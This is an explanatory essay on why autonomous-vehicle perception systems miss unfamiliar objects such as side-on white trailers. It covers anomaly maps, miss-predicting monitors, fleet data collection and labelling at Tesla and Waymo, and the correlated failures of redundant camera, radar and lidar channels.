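An anomaly map gives every pixel a score, whether or not the detector has drawn a box there. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, sped up a leading method of this kind until it could process 75 frames a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle. The method divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. For each of 19 familiar classes, such as road, sky and car, it calculates how typical the patch is of that class on a scale from 0 to 1. The anomaly score is

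1 − the highest typicality for any class

A patch that scores 0.03 for sky and less for every other class gets an anomaly score of 0.97. If a pale trailer looks enough like sky to score 0.60, its anomaly score is only 0.40. An ordinary car that the box detector has missed should also get a low anomaly score, because the map responds to how strange an object looks rather than to whether the detector missed it.

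De Martino and colleagues tested it on LostAndFound, a set of 1,203 images with small obstacles that the set's makers had chosen and placed on the road. With the threshold set to flag 95% of obstacle pixels, the method wrongly flagged 1.81% of the other pixels in the road area. If that area fills a quarter of the image, this comes to about 9,500 pixels per frame. When the researchers scored the whole image instead, the false-alarm rate rose to 70.49%.

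Most published results for such road scenes cover only the road area. A system restricted to that area while driving would ignore most of a trailer's side, which appears against trees and sky in the car's camera image.

Railway images, which the researchers scored in full, gave an intermediate result. At the same 5% miss rate, the best version wrongly flagged 29.77% of pixels. The obstacles in this test were artificial ones added to real scenes.

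The figures are much lower on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark with two parts, one with larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and one with small obstacles on the road (*SAFe*, 2026). On the first part, *LARAD* (2026) reports that, at a 5% miss rate, its method wrongly flagged 2.51% of pixels and the best rival 1.98%. Here too, researchers decided what to include. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists seven main categories in a similar collection, RoadAnomaly, including animals and unusual vehicles. Good results on these objects are encouraging, but they can't show how often a method would miss objects that nobody thought to photograph.

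Missing 5% of pixels is also different from missing 5% of objects. Suppose 90 large obstacles cover 10,000 pixels each and ten small ones cover 1,000 each. A method that misses all ten small obstacles misses 10% of the obstacles but only 1.1% of the pixels.

### Occupied space without a class

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates which ones are filled. Many such networks also classify each filled cube, but a planner can avoid a filled cube without knowing its class. It can avoid an overturned truck, for example, even if the network doesn't recognize it as a truck. This removes one cause of blind spots, since the car no longer depends on a list of classes to find an obstacle.

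It helps only if the network marks the cubes as filled. A camera-based network has to learn from examples what filled space looks like, and it could still mark a sky-coloured trailer as empty air. The network can also mislabel what fills the space. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that existing occupancy networks often assign unknown objects to rare known classes with too much confidence. One network labelled a piece of clothing as a cyclist. This mistake would have little effect on a planner that only has to avoid the space, but one that predicts movement might expect the clothing to move like a cyclist.

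*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) inserted artificial anomalies into recorded driving scenes to test whether occupancy networks can flag unknown objects. This gives exact ground truth for the inserted objects, but the researchers again chose them.

### Disagreement between frames or cameras

A detector's output can reveal a problem if it changes when the scene hardly does. If a detector reports a stopped car in half of all frames, and the frames are independent, its output will stay the same for ten frames in a row only about 0.2% of the time. These changes are a warning even if no confidence score is low. Two cameras with overlapping views allow a similar check, because an object in both views should produce a box in both.

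The warning has to come early. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle, whose tracker drops an object after the detector misses it for nine frames in a row. Five more missed frames then lead to a crash. A monitor that responds to the first few misses leaves most of those 14 frames to react, whereas one that waits for the tracker to drop the vehicle leaves only five.

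At Delray Beach, where the camera software did not detect the truck consistently, such a check might have produced a warning. It would rarely reveal a complete blind spot. If the detector reports an object in one frame out of 1,000, it will miss the object in all of ten successive frames about 99% of the time, and the check will find no inconsistency. The detector's outputs for two cameras will usually match as well.

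### A second network that predicts misses

Developers can train a second network to predict the first one's failures instead of designing a measure of uncertainty by hand. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) first train a detector and freeze its weights. They then run it on labelled images it was not trained on and mark every frame in which it misses at least one labelled object. The second network receives a summary of the detector's internal activity at four depths and learns to predict whether the frame is marked. Because this summary is its only input, it can run on the road without labels.

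A common measure for such monitors is AUROC, the probability that a random frame with a miss gets a higher alarm score than a random frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5. With one detector, Keser and Knoll's monitor scored 0.84 on KITTI and failed to flag 20% of the frames with misses. On the more varied BDD100K, it scored only 0.72 but failed to flag just 3% of such frames. A monitor can achieve such a low rate by raising many alarms. Keser and Knoll do not give a false-alarm rate, but their F1 score, which combines the share of misses caught with the share of alarms that are correct, implies that about 31% of the alarms on BDD100K were false.

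In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, another collection of driving recordings. In 918 of those frames, or 15%, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead. Their monitor tracks simple statistics of the detector's activity over four frames taken half a second apart.

The detector's own confidence was worse than useless as an alarm. When the researchers treated a frame as suspicious if its most confident box had a low score, AUROC was 0.436. They suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one box is likely to score highly. The best version of the monitor reached 0.704. Even a simple comparison with the most similar miss-free training frames reached 0.617, which supports the idea that misses leave a trace inside the network. The trace is faint, though, as the monitor's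 false alarms show:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of frames of each kind. At the 95% setting, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability to about 4%. A car that braked at every alarm would brake in most frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a lightweight addition to other evidence rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

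In both experiments, the misses used to train and test the monitors were of labelled people and vehicles, not unknown objects. If annotators never label recumbents, a frame in which the detector misses one is counted as having no misses, so the monitor learns not to raise an alarm.

Rabiee and Biswas reduce this dependence on human labels by having robots compare one perception method's output with other measurements and use the inconsistencies as training examples. If a camera-based method reports open floor where a depth sensor detects a chair, the robot records an error without an annotator. The researchers report that their monitors learned to predict errors in camera-based depth measurement and mapping. The approach should extend to missed objects, but the robot can learn only from misses that another measurement reveals.

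### Confidence on rare objects

An average can hide poor confidence scores even where the detector does draw boxes. Suppose 1,000 boxes all have 95% confidence. 980 have common labels, and 940 of those are right. The other 20 have a rare label, and only ten are right. Overall, 950 of the 1,000 boxes are right, so the calibration is perfect on average, even though boxes with the rare label have 95% confidence and are right only half the time.

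The evidence on real networks is mixed. *OCCUQ* (2025) shows a construction site where a separate measure of unfamiliarity, based on the network's internal features, correctly gave high uncertainty around rare road signs. The standard confidence methods in the same comparison did not show this uncertainty. In *ProOOD*, Zhang and colleagues describe poor calibration on rare classes as a general weakness of current occupancy networks and trace it to training data in which those classes make up less than 2% of the samples.

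High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a detector is right about a rare kind of object. Developers can check and correct the scores for each kind separately if they have enough labelled boxes, but if the detector never reports a kind, there are no scores to correct.

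## Collecting more data

If a detector misses trailers seen from the side because few of its training images show them, its developers can collect and label more such images and retrain it. Millions of customers' cars constantly encounter trailers at angles that a single test car would hardly ever encounter, so some companies with large fleets expect blind spots to disappear as those cars record more driving.

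A large fleet can collect many examples of rare events. In the February 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, estimated that the fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. If a trailer blocks the lane side-on once in a million hours of driving, the fleet encounters about 1,600 of them a year. A test car driven for 2,000 hours a year would encounter one every 500 years.

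False alarms are also much less of a problem when collecting data than when driving. A car would be unusable if it braked for nothing 10,000 times for every real obstacle. But if one recorded clip in 10,000 shows a real miss, and a person can check each clip in ten seconds, finding a miss takes about 28 hours of work. A company can afford that, so it can use signals that are much too weak to act on in traffic.

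Elluswamy showed a recording in which a Tesla brakes for a skidding car before that car hits a barrier, and he credited the early braking to large amounts of data on rare events. The company chose the recording, so it isn't evidence of how often this works. Fortune (2025) reported broader, crowd-sourced data from drivers, in which FSD's highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724 in about half a year. It is unclear how much of the increase came from more data rather than other software changes, and the figures include only problems that a driver noticed.

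### How a clip becomes training data

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company finds and addresses weaknesses in its driving. Automated systems and feedback from riders and communities flag driving that could be better. Waymo extracts the relevant recordings, labels them with software called auto-labelers and retrains its models. It then tests the new version in simulation and applies its safety framework before release.

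One of the flagging systems is the Critic, an AI model that analyses driving for undesirable behaviour. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But the company adapts the Critic, the driving software and the simulator from the same foundation model, a large general network, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The Critic can analyse a drive after it has ended, which should help it detect problems. Still, if the foundation model does not respond to some kind of object, the Critic may rate a drive past that object as faultless. Neither post reports how often the Critic overlooks something.

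Tesla doesn't upload everything its cars record, because most driving is uneventful. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said the company chooses what to upload using explicit triggers, small networks that search for particular scenes, and comparisons between the model's predictions and what then happened. His later examples of interesting scenes were a school bus and a fire engine crossing the road. Tesla already had more than 200 triggers in 2021, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). Some responded to disagreement between two cameras or between the camera and the radar. Others detected situations that engineers knew were difficult, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on top. Tesla also ran its network in "shadow mode", where the software runs in customers' cars without controlling them.

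Software that labels recorded clips doesn't have to run in real time, so it can use networks that would be unsuitable for driving. Electrek (2021) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's computer vision team, describing some new networks as "too raw to run in the car" but useful for automatic labelling. Labelling can also use data from sensors that the finished system won't use. Tesla combined its training video with radar data and human labels while preparing to drop radar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

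Before releasing a new network, Tesla tests it on replays of past failures. One of Elluswamy's examples was a car that drove too close to a pedestrian until the driver intervened. These replays can confirm that Tesla has fixed a known fault, but someone has to notice the fault first.

### One white trailer and three triggers

Suppose a car with its driving software switched on is travelling at 30 metres per second when a white trailer crosses the road 200 metres ahead. The camera's detector outputs no box for it. Three seconds later the trailer has left the lane, the car is still 110 metres away, and nobody has braked.

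A trigger based on driver interventions would not have saved a clip at Williston, because the driver did not intervene. It would have saved one if the trailer had crossed more slowly and the driver had braked.

A trigger that saves clips with low-confidence detections won't save the clip either, because a missed object has no confidence score. A weak box with a score of 0.3 could activate it, so it works better for objects that the detector partly recognises than for a complete blind spot.

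Whether a disagreement trigger catches the trailer depends on what the software compares. If two cameras feed the same network, it will probably miss the trailer in both images, so there will be no disagreement. A radar should receive a strong echo from the trailer, and the software would then save the clip because the radar and camera disagree. But the software might discard the echo first, because a vehicle crossing at right angles has almost no speed of its own along the radar's line of sight and can resemble a bridge or a road sign. If the software keeps such echoes, bridges and signs would also fill the collection with useless clips. A car with only cameras can't make this comparison.

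Of the three triggers, only disagreement between camera and radar catches this trailer. Tesla's comparison of prediction with outcome could catch a different case, in which a human driver brakes for a trailer while the software, running without controlling the car, would have kept going. If the trailer clears the lane in time, the driver and the software both hold their speed, so there is no difference to detect.

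A trigger could also look for unusual scenes without using the detector's boxes. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) reports success in finding novel scenes by comparing numerical representations based on language. "A truck across the road" should stand out from descriptions of ordinary motorway driving, but only if the model that produces the representations responds to the trailer.

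The saved clip must then be labelled correctly. Suppose the automatic labeller is a larger version of the detector, trained on the same human labels. If it also misses the trailer, the clip enters the training set labelled as an empty road, and retraining reinforces the blind spot that the clip could have fixed.

### Why the share of missing labels matters

The damage from missing labels depends on how many objects of the same kind still have one. Suppose the labeller marks a share s of them, and the network can't tell the marked ones from the rest. If the network gives all of them the score p, then under the usual logarithmic loss its average loss on them is

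−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest when the network's score equals the fraction of such objects that the labeller marks (p = s). If the labeller marks 70% of cyclists, the network learns to score cyclists at 0.7, still far above its score for empty road. If the labeller marks only 50%, the score falls to 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.6 would discard every cyclist. If the labeller never marks side-on trailers, the network learns to score them near zero.

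In an experiment that fits this pattern, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018, *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*) removed labels at random from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of everyday photographs, and trained a detector on the remaining labels. Mean average precision (mAP), a common score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes, fell from 81.3 to 76.8 when 30% of the labels were removed and to 69.1 when half were. The detector still ranked unlabelled objects above the background, but with lower confidence.

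Wu and colleagues also trained a version that ignored the places where they had removed labels, so it did not learn to treat those objects as background. With 30% of the labels removed, it scored 79.3. A little over half of the drop in score therefore came from training the network to treat real objects as background, and the rest came from having fewer examples.

These results are encouraging for a fleet whose labels have scattered gaps. But the researchers removed labels evenly across all classes, so the detector still had many labelled examples of each. If a labeller omits one kind of object altogether, the detector has no labelled examples of it to learn from.

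### Do models inherit their labeller's misses?

Human labels already have many gaps. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four widely used image collections, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. Experts then reviewed a sample of images to estimate how many visible objects still had no label:

| Collection | Visible objects without a label, originally | After relabelling | Missing labels for larger, clear objects |
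|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The last column gives the number of objects at least 40 pixels high, and whose class the annotators largely agreed on, as a percentage of the original labels. KITTI's first figure overstates the problem because it includes areas that the original annotators deliberately marked "don't care". Most of the missing objects were small, hidden or crowded together. The last column is more relevant to a nearby trailer, which is none of these, and the percentages there are still not negligible.

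Automatic labelling can repair many human omissions, but not all of them. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels high, they found 330 missing or badly placed labels. Checking only the boxes that one detector proposed would have led people to 186 of these errors, and checking another detector's boxes would have led them to 260. The detectors missed the remaining 44% and 21%, and up to 66% when the researchers included pedestrians of any size, mainly because they proposed no box in the right place.

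A model can also outperform the model that labelled its training data. In self-training, developers train a model on a small labelled set, use it to label more images, and train a successor on those. *Adaptive Self-Training for Object Detection* (2022) started with human labels for 10% of the data. The initial detector had a mean average precision of 23.9, and its three successors reached 31.6, 32.7 and 33.3. In *Label-Efficient 3D Object Detection For Road-Side Units* (2024), which used lidar, later rounds detected objects that the first pass had missed, although false detections also carried over from round to round.

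These gains show that a student need not copy all of its teacher's misses. The formula for missing labels suggests why, and where the gains stop. If the teacher finds 70% of cyclists and its misses are random, the student scores all cyclists at about 0.7 and finds most of those the teacher missed. But if the teacher finds only 5% of side-on trailers, the student scores them all at about 0.05, and a cut-off then removes even the few the teacher found.

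Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured this kind of divergence in image and text classification. In one test, they trained a model on 25 labelled pictures for each of ten classes, plus unlabelled pictures. Accuracy on cars, already high, improved further, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When they cut the labels for half the classes to 12 each, accuracy on dogs fell. They write that collecting more labels for weak classes may reduce the gap. An average gain can therefore hide a loss on one class, though the size of the effect may not carry over to finding objects on a road, which is harder than classifying pictures.

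Filtering can't fix omissions, because a filter only deletes boxes. *Learning 3D Perception from Others' Predictions* (2024), in which one car learns from another car's detections, describes missing objects as "much harder to be recovered" than false ones are to remove. *Boxes2Pixels* (2026), on defect detection, proposes a partial remedy in which the student model's own answer replaces the teacher model's "background" label during training if the student's score for a defect exceeds a threshold. This should help with occasional omissions, but if the teacher always leaves out the same thing, the student's score may never reach the threshold.

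### Labelling with hindsight

A labeller working on a recording can use later frames, which a moving car does not have yet. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Once Detected, Never Lost*, built a lidar labeller that uses them. It runs a detector over the recording, links the detections into tracks, and extends each track forwards and backwards in time. A second network then uses all the lidar points along the track to correct every box. A car that the detector first finds at 40 metres can therefore get labels in earlier frames, when it was further away.

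The researchers tested this on the Waymo Open Dataset's validation set, which was kept out of training and contains about a million labelled vehicle boxes. The share of these boxes that overlapped no prediction fell from 2.05% to 0.87% when they extended the tracks forward, and to 0.48% when they extended them in both directions. For pedestrians, it fell from 2.21% to 0.53%. Half of the boxes still missed contained fewer than five lidar points. On a sample that earlier researchers had relabelled, the system scored higher than human annotators on vehicles.

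Hindsight could work well for the white trailer. The truck at Williston was oncoming before it turned, so a labeller might find it from the front and carry the track into the side-on frames. If a truck comes out of a driveway and then drives off ahead of the car, the labeller could find it from behind and work backwards. This works only if the detector finds the truck in at least one frame, and an overturned truck may look equally strange in all of them. People made the reference labels, so the 0.48% also excludes any objects they left out.

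Motion can help find objects to label without a trained detector. *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) combines movement in lidar data with a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures paired with text, to label road users of any kind without human three-dimensional labels. A moving trailer would qualify even if nobody had put trailers on a list of classes. Motion cannot be used to find a truck lying still on the road, but the detector trained on these labels can also search for stationary objects that a user describes in words.

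Vision-language models are trained on far more varied pictures than any driving collection contains, so they may recognise objects that a driving detector has never encountered. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) shows examples of general photographs labelled by such models. The models labelled some objects that people had missed, including a pizza on a plate. They did worse on very rare classes, labelling a steak knife as an ordinary knife and a car battery as a box, or leaving the battery out. For avoiding obstacles, labelling an object "box" is a much less serious error than not labelling it. The pictures were selected, so they don't establish how often either error occurs.

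### More volume or better targeting

Collecting more driving data helps only if it includes kinds of object that the training data lack. Suppose 100 unusual kinds each appear once in a million hours of driving, 1,000 kinds once in ten million hours, and 10,000 kinds once in a hundred million. Each group as a whole accounts for one encounter per 10,000 hours. If a tenfold increase in data provides enough examples for one more group, it removes only that group's share of the risk. Nobody knows whether roads follow this pattern, but it shows why blind spots may not fall steadily as data grows.

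Tesla's fleet logs 4.4 million hours a day, so even an object that turns up once in a hundred million hours appears about every 23 days. Tesla therefore has less trouble encountering rare objects than recognising which recordings contain them.

Waymo writes in a post that its larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as large language models, whose average performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. The post gives no results for rare objects. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), which uses a learned simulator to make artificial training scenes, reports some. In one experiment, the researchers regenerated the whole training set, which nearly doubled the number of frames and raised the detector's overall mAP by 2.08 points. Bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles had the fewest labelled boxes. The extra frames barely improved results for motorcycles and construction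 vehicles, and made them worse for bicycles.

The researchers then had the system measure which classes the detector handled badly and generate scenes for those. Performance improved on all three classes, and overall performance kept rising over three rounds. This suggests that targeted collection is better than simply adding more data, although regenerated versions of old scenes are a poor substitute for data from new roads. The targeting also relied on a labelled validation set. If the labels omit side-on trailers, missing them doesn't lower the detector's score, so the system doesn't generate scenes with trailers.

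### Driving without an object list

End-to-end training could avoid part of the labelling problem. In Tesla's current system, a single network takes in camera video and other data and outputs steering and acceleration. Elluswamy says the network no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. His main argument is that a fixed interface between perception and planning loses information. A trailer that scores too low to enter an object list could still affect whether an end-to-end network brakes.

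The training signal is also different, because a recording of a driver braking for a white trailer contains the correct response even if no labeller has drawn a box around the trailer. This is probably the best answer to the objection about inherited labels, but it applies only when the driver had to react. When a trailer clears the lane early and the driver keeps going, the recorded action is the same as on an empty road, so imitating it doesn't teach the network to respond to trailers.

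Learning the right cause of an action is also difficult. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video and other data amount to about two billion units of input, from which the network must produce two numbers. He warns that it can learn spurious correlations. For instance, in most recordings of hard braking on a motorway, the car ahead may brake too. A network that responds mainly to brake lights will do well on those recordings but fail when a trailer crosses an otherwise empty road.

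Such a failure is harder to trace without an object list. Tesla says engineers can prompt the same network to output objects, occupied space or an explanation in words, and can attach probes (small additional outputs) for debugging. These outputs are useful, but they don't show what caused an action. The network might mark the trailer's space as occupied and still plan to drive on, or brake correctly while its object output is empty.

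Waymo objects that pure end-to-end systems risk becoming black boxes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive adds that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot simply reload. Waymo is a competitor and has not published a comparison of the two designs on rare objects. Waymo says it trains its own model end to end but also has it output explicit objects, which other software uses to check planned actions. The planner also receives learned numerical summaries of the scene, so an object missing from the explicit output might still affect the plan.

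Developers can compare each entry in an explicit list with ground truth. With a pure end-to-end system, they could instead run the same recording with and without the trailer and compare the planned speeds. If the speeds are identical when the car should brake, the network isn't using the trailer to plan its speed, regardless of the probe results.

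## Adding independent sensors and emergency systems

Prediction errors, confidence scores and automatic labels all depend on how a network responds to sensor data. If a camera network responds to a pale trailer exactly as it responds to sky, no later software can recover the trailer from the network's output. A laser pulse that bounces off the trailer provides independent evidence, because its return time depends on the trailer's distance, not on what the camera network has learned. This is the basis of the view that only evidence from outside the loop can correct a blind spot.

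Suppose a camera's detector misses 1% of objects in every frame. If the odds that an object is present start out even, five empty frames lower them to about 1 in 95. Now add a second sensor that reports a real obstacle 90% of the time and a non-existent one 1% of the time, with errors unrelated to the camera's. One report from it multiplies the odds by 90, making them roughly even again, which is ample reason to brake. But a tracker that treats the camera's misses as independent from frame to frame would have lowered the odds to about 1 in 95,000 after the same five frames. The second sensor's report would raise them only to about 1 in 1,100, and the tracker might well discard it as noise.

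A guard avoids this problem if it has its own sensor and doesn't use the tracker's odds. A guard is a separate, simpler system that checks the main system's actions and can override them, as automatic emergency braking does. It doesn't have to identify an obstacle or plan a route around it. It can also help when it reacts late. A car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour that starts braking hard 50 metres from a trailer still hits it, but at about 42 kilometres per hour and with a seventh of its original kinetic energy.

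### What radar and lidar receive from a pale trailer

Lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't need contrast between the trailer and the sky. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, neighbouring points are 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres. A trailer side 12 metres long and 2.5 metres high would then return nearly 700 points, all from well above the road. A lidar detector trained only on cars might still fail to detect the trailer. But an engineer could write a simple rule, without any training examples, to brake for any large cluster of points at that height in the lane.

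*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces among the things that weaken or scatter lidar's signal. Radar is more reliable in bad weather, but indirect reflections can produce ghost targets.

The flat metal side of a trailer gives a strong radar echo when it squarely faces the car. If the trailer is at an angle, its side reflects most of the signal away from the car, which leaves weaker echoes from the wheels, edges and frame.

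Speed doesn't distinguish a crossing trailer from a bridge or a road sign, so the radar software would also need the object's height, which many older car radars measured poorly or not at all. From a radar half a metre above the ground, the middle of a trailer's side 100 metres away is about 1 degree above horizontal, and a sign 5.5 metres up at the same distance is about 3 degrees above. A radar with a beam several degrees tall can't reliably separate the two.

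Designers therefore had a reason to discard such echoes. If a motorway has one bridge or overhead sign per kilometre, and a truck blocks the lane once in a million kilometres, a car that braked for every stationary echo would brake wrongly a million times for each time it was right. Ignoring the echoes is a defensible compromise in a driver-assistance system, where the driver is supposed to be watching, but it is much harder to defend in a car with nobody at the wheel. Newer imaging radars also measure elevation, which makes the compromise less necessary.

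### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a Twitter post in which Elon Musk gave two reasons for Tesla's decision to stop using radar. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and silicon neural networks are the only way to a general solution.

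A noisy second sensor can make an estimate worse if the software gives its measurements too much weight. Suppose the camera's estimate of another car's sideways position has a typical error of 0.5 metres and the radar's has one of 2 metres. With the best possible weights, the combined error is 0.49 metres, only slightly better than the camera alone. With equal weights, it is 1.03 metres, about twice the camera's error. If engineers can't tell how reliable the radar is from one moment to the next, they may get better estimates without it.

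The car also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors conflict, such as when the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1% of obstacles and falsely detects one on 1% of clear stretches of road. If either sensor can trigger braking, the pair misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes unnecessarily on about 2% of clear stretches. If both must agree, as Tesla's emergency braking required at Delray Beach, unnecessary braking falls to 0.01% of clear stretches, but the pair misses about 2% of obstacles, twice as many as one sensor alone.

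These are good arguments about objects that the camera detects, but they don't apply to a blind spot. If the camera network never reports a trailer, it has no signal for the radar's noise to spoil. The comparison with human drivers shows that eyes and a brain are enough to drive, but not that today's cameras and networks are. People also overlook large objects in plain view. Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would stop at human senses when it can buy better ones.

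### The case for several sensors

Supporters of lidar and radar argue that each sensor works in conditions where another fails, but this benefit depends on how the sensors are combined. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) objects to the traditional practice of combining camera, radar and lidar into a single sensing channel. Their fields of view overlap, but the subsystems aren't independent, so mud on the camera lens, or a large metal plate on the road that causes radar errors, can corrupt the shared result. The alternative is to build one complete channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar, each sufficient for driving on its own. The supplier Mobileye has pursued this design under the name True Redundancy.

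Combining sensors can also hide a fault. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion methods can keep working with degraded data without identifying which sensor is faulty. They released a toolkit with 94 routines for adding artificial faults to recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Engineers can use it to test whether a diagnosis system identifies the faulty sensor.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether adding radar and lidar to cameras helps. NHTSA's investigation EA26002 concerns crashes of camera-only cars in glare and dust. Jalopnik writes that such conditions have little effect on radar or lidar, but airborne dust does degrade lidar, as does fog. Crowd-sourced figures for Tesla's camera-only software improved sharply in 2025, while Waymo recalled robotaxis with cameras, radar and lidar because they hit gates and chains. None of this isolates the effect of the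 sensors, because the two companies also differ in software, maps and where they drive. A fairer test would run the same recorded drives through the same software with and without each sensor, and count the misses for each kind of object.

A regulator can't easily reverse Tesla's decision to drop radar. Jalopnik notes that Tesla could in theory reactivate the radar in older cars, but that cars built since the change have none. The likely remedy for those newer cars is another software update.

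### When both channels miss the same object

Two sensors offer little protection if they miss the same objects. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, analyse systems with two channels, such as a reactor protection system in which either channel can order a shutdown. For a case chosen at random,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

Assuming failure independence means assuming that the covariance between the two channels' misses is zero. The covariance is positive if a miss by one channel makes a miss by the other more likely, and negative if it makes a miss by the other less likely.

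Suppose each channel misses 1 case in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 1 case in 1,000,000. Now suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is so difficult that both channels always miss it, and that their other misses are independent. The joint rate is then

0.0001 + 0.9999 × (0.0009 / 0.9999)² ≈ 0.000101

or about 1 in 9,900. Nearly all of this comes from the difficult cases. Each channel still misses only 1 case in 1,000, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Improving them separately might not help either. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of the other misses, each channel would miss only about 1 case in 5,300, but the joint rate would still be about 1 in 10,000. A third channel would make no difference if it also missed the difficult cases.

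The correlation between the channels' misses in this example is only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that both always miss together. For two channels that each miss 1 case in 1,000, the joint rate depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation between misses | How often both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
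| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to measure, makes joint misses eleven times as frequent as independence predicts.

Hardware engineers express the same problem as a beta factor, the probability that when one channel fails, the others also fail from the same cause. In the example it is about 10%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites earlier work on redundant hardware that had some data for values between 7% and 40%. If these applied to two sensors that each miss 1 case in 1,000, both would miss between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 2,500 cases. Littlewood doubts that the factor stays constant as components improve. It could rise if engineers remove the separate faults and leave the shared ones, as in the example.

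### Why difficult cases coincide

Littlewood illustrates the cause with an emergency cooling system that has two identical pumps and needs only one to start. Suppose each pump fails 10% of the time on average. If the risk is 10% in every environment, and the pumps fail independently within each one, both fail 1% of the time. But if both pumps always fail in one environment in ten and never fail in the rest, both fail 10% of the time, so the second pump adds no protection.

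If two channels of the same type fail independently in any given environment, the rate at which both fail is the average failure rate squared plus the variance of the failure rate across environments. With the all-or-nothing environments, that is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Eckhardt and Lee applied the same reasoning to software in 1985. They showed that programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are harder for everyone. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

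Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. They showed that using different methods reduces joint failures. In theory, two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which happens when one method handles well the inputs that the other handles badly.

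A camera and a lidar might come close to this. Suppose that half of all cases are in poor light, where the camera misses 0.19% of objects and the lidar 0.01%, and the other half are in conditions where those figures are reversed. Each sensor misses 0.1% overall. If their misses are independent within each condition, both miss 1 case in about 5.3 million, about a fifth of the rate given by the usual calculation. If the same conditions were instead difficult for both sensors, both would miss 1 case in about 550,000. Physically different sensors are therefore worth having, but the size of the benefit depends on which conditions are difficult for each sensor.

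Using different sensors also doesn't guarantee against shared design faults. Littlewood and colleagues accept that using different physical principles reduces the correlation between physical failures, but they write that it does not guarantee that processing faults will be independent. Two crashes in Florida may illustrate this. A camera network that performs poorly on side-on trailers and a radar filter that discards crossing traffic work in completely different ways, but both can result from designing for vehicles travelling along the same path, an assumption the developers could share even if they shared no code.

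### Measured overlap

Experiments have found that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently, but that combining them can still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues describe one by Knight and Leveson (1986), who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average does not guarantee the reliability of a particular system.

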